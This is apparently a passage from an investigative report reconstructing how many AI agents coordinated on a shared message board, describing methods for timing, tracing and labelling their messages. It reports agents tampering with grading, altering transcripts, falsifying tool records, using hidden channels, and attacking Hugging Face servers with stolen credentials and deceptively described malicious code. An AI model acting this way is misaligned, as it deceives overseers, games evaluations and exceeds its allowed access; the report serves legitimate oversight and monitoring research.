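1. A program looked for places where an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date.
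2. It rejected times that conflicted with the start or end of the run, or with the order of the transcript.
3. Between two known times, it spaced the transcript's messages evenly.
4. Before the first known time and after the last, it extended the trend if at least four nearby times fitted a straight line. Otherwise it used the recorded start or end of the run.

They also adjusted the method for container resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state.

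Even spacing works badly when one action takes much longer than the rest. Suppose an agent's 100th message is from 10:00 and its 200th from 10:50. Even spacing puts the 150th at 10:25. But if a single command before the 150th message took 40 minutes, and the other steps took about six seconds each, the correct time is about 10:45.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the remaining ones. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Because known times tend to cluster, these tests give little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in stretches of a transcript where known times are rare.

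OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the transcript had supplied a time that was correct to within a few seconds. The other ten times were estimates, correct to within a few minutes.

Errors of this size hardly matter for a graph of activity per hour. The investigators' graphs show that message traffic peaked on 11 July. They also show that the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server.

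The estimates are much less useful for ordering individual actions by different agents. If 500 agents each acted once every ten seconds, they would take 600 actions in 12 seconds, which is the median error. Estimates this uncertain couldn't establish F2 in the worked log.

According to one time estimate, an agent falsified a tool record before the message board existed. The investigators think either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the classifier mistook an ordinary record for a false one.

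The investigators compared when runs ended and found patterns that no single transcript could show. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably killed these agents, because their budgets were unlikely to all run out at the same time. But they didn't check the ends of those transcripts, and some transcripts in the dataset appear to be incomplete.

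On 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. Another agent then warned the board to abandon a risky experiment because its volunteers had stopped posting. The timing suggests that the experiment had disabled them, but the investigators had no chance to confirm this.

### Tracing messages to their writers and readers

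The board didn't record who had read each entry. To find out, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through each context window and pick the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important messages the agent read and reacted to. They then matched the written messages with the read ones. Each match gives an edge like the one from B3 to A2 in the worked log.

The resulting database had about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board itself contained. The investigators attribute the excess partly to duplicates, but mostly to messages that agents had tried and failed to post. An operator who builds a causal graph this way should check that each write succeeded, since a failed post can't have influenced other agents.

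The model also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. These ratings estimate actual influence, whereas the happened-before relation shows only that influence was possible, but they are still a model's judgments. The investigators used them mainly to show which projects had the most influence.

The agents' mailboxes show why it helps to know which agent read what. On 9 July, one agent created a directory where others could leave messages for it. A second agent did the same about five hours later, and a third did so about eight hours after that. In its reasoning, the second agent treated the mailbox as a new convention, and the investigators think it invented the idea independently, although wall-clock order makes the idea seem to spread from one agent to the next. The first clear case of copying they found came seven minutes after the third mailbox appeared,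 when another agent inspected that mailbox and made its own.

The links also revealed chains of command. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 randomly chosen trajectories, 9 had received assignments from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. Agents that received an assignment may not have carried it out.

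Some links span long periods. On the morning of 9 July, the board's founder asked for Hugging Face login credentials. Another agent found some and posted them more than 25 hours later. In wall-clock order, thousands of messages probably separate the request from the result, so a monitor would need an explicit link to connect them. The investigators could say only that the second agent had likely received the task from a third.

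Names on the board also caused confusion. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and later learned that it was an agent's name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Tracing messages to transcripts made the investigators more confident that a name usually referred to one agent.

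Tracing also showed how many transcripts were missing. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators sampled 100 board messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writer of only three of them. OpenAI later found six. It then supplied a larger set of transcripts, which it selected by searching for the main board's name.

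With this larger set, the investigators sampled another 100 messages. For 93 of them, an analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message. For six more it found only the probable source, and for the last one it found no source. If agents outside the dataset had written 5% of all messages, a sample of 100 would include one or none of theirs only about 4% of the time. This supports the investigators' estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Any operator whose agents share a message channel can run the same check.

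### Labelling the shared projects

To see what the agents were working on together, the investigators had an analysis agent draw up 56 categories of work. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, then assigned the messages in the reconstructed database to these categories, using the context in which agents had written and read them. The investigators did not have time to check exactly what context GPT-5.6 Terra received.

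The labels showed several projects that involved dozens or hundreds of agents. Before the attack on Hugging Face, most of the board's activity was aimed at replacing the programs the agents had to exploit with easier ones, altering the agents' transcripts, and tampering with the grading. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of messages and files concerned the attack.

The classifier often confused altering transcripts with tampering with the grading, so the investigators merged the two categories. This made the graphs more reliable, but they no longer show how much work went into each.

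These categories are hard to separate because one project often served another, as with B's note in the worked log. During the attack, the coordinator asked other agents to look for infrastructure that might let them replace their target programs. That assignment belongs to both the attack, because of where the agents were searching, and the replacement project, because of what they hoped to find.

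For some other labels, the investigators used fixed text patterns, such as when they tried to find automatic messages that agents had arranged to send when the scorer read a certain file. The patterns matched 351 entries, but the investigators expect most of these to be false positives, partly because agents sometimes triggered the messages themselves by accident. The text was the same whether the scorer or an agent triggered the message, so the investigators could tell the two apart only by looking at the surrounding events.

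### Missing and falsified records

The agents also communicated outside the copied board, including in other parts of the repository and through outside services. These were hidden channels for anyone who had only the copy. OpenAI estimated that the copy contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the repository, and the investigators' scans suggested that little of the relevant communication took place elsewhere.

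Most transcripts were incomplete. Some ended early, and container resets had erased parts of others. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages there that it didn't remember sending. A monitor should allow for this memory loss as it would for compaction. It also needs the board's messages to see everything the agent did.

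Agents had also falsified some tool records. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, and know that their search missed others. All the cases they found were small tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. No serialization can correct a false record, so an operator would need an independent one, such as a log kept by the machine that ran the command.

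### Errors by the models that read the logs

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them.

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

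This may be a drawback of grouping by agent, since each transcript contains the agent's own justification at length. Reading several agents' logs together might not help if the agents all share that justification, as many on this board did. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it deliberately misled them, although they found no specific case of it lying.
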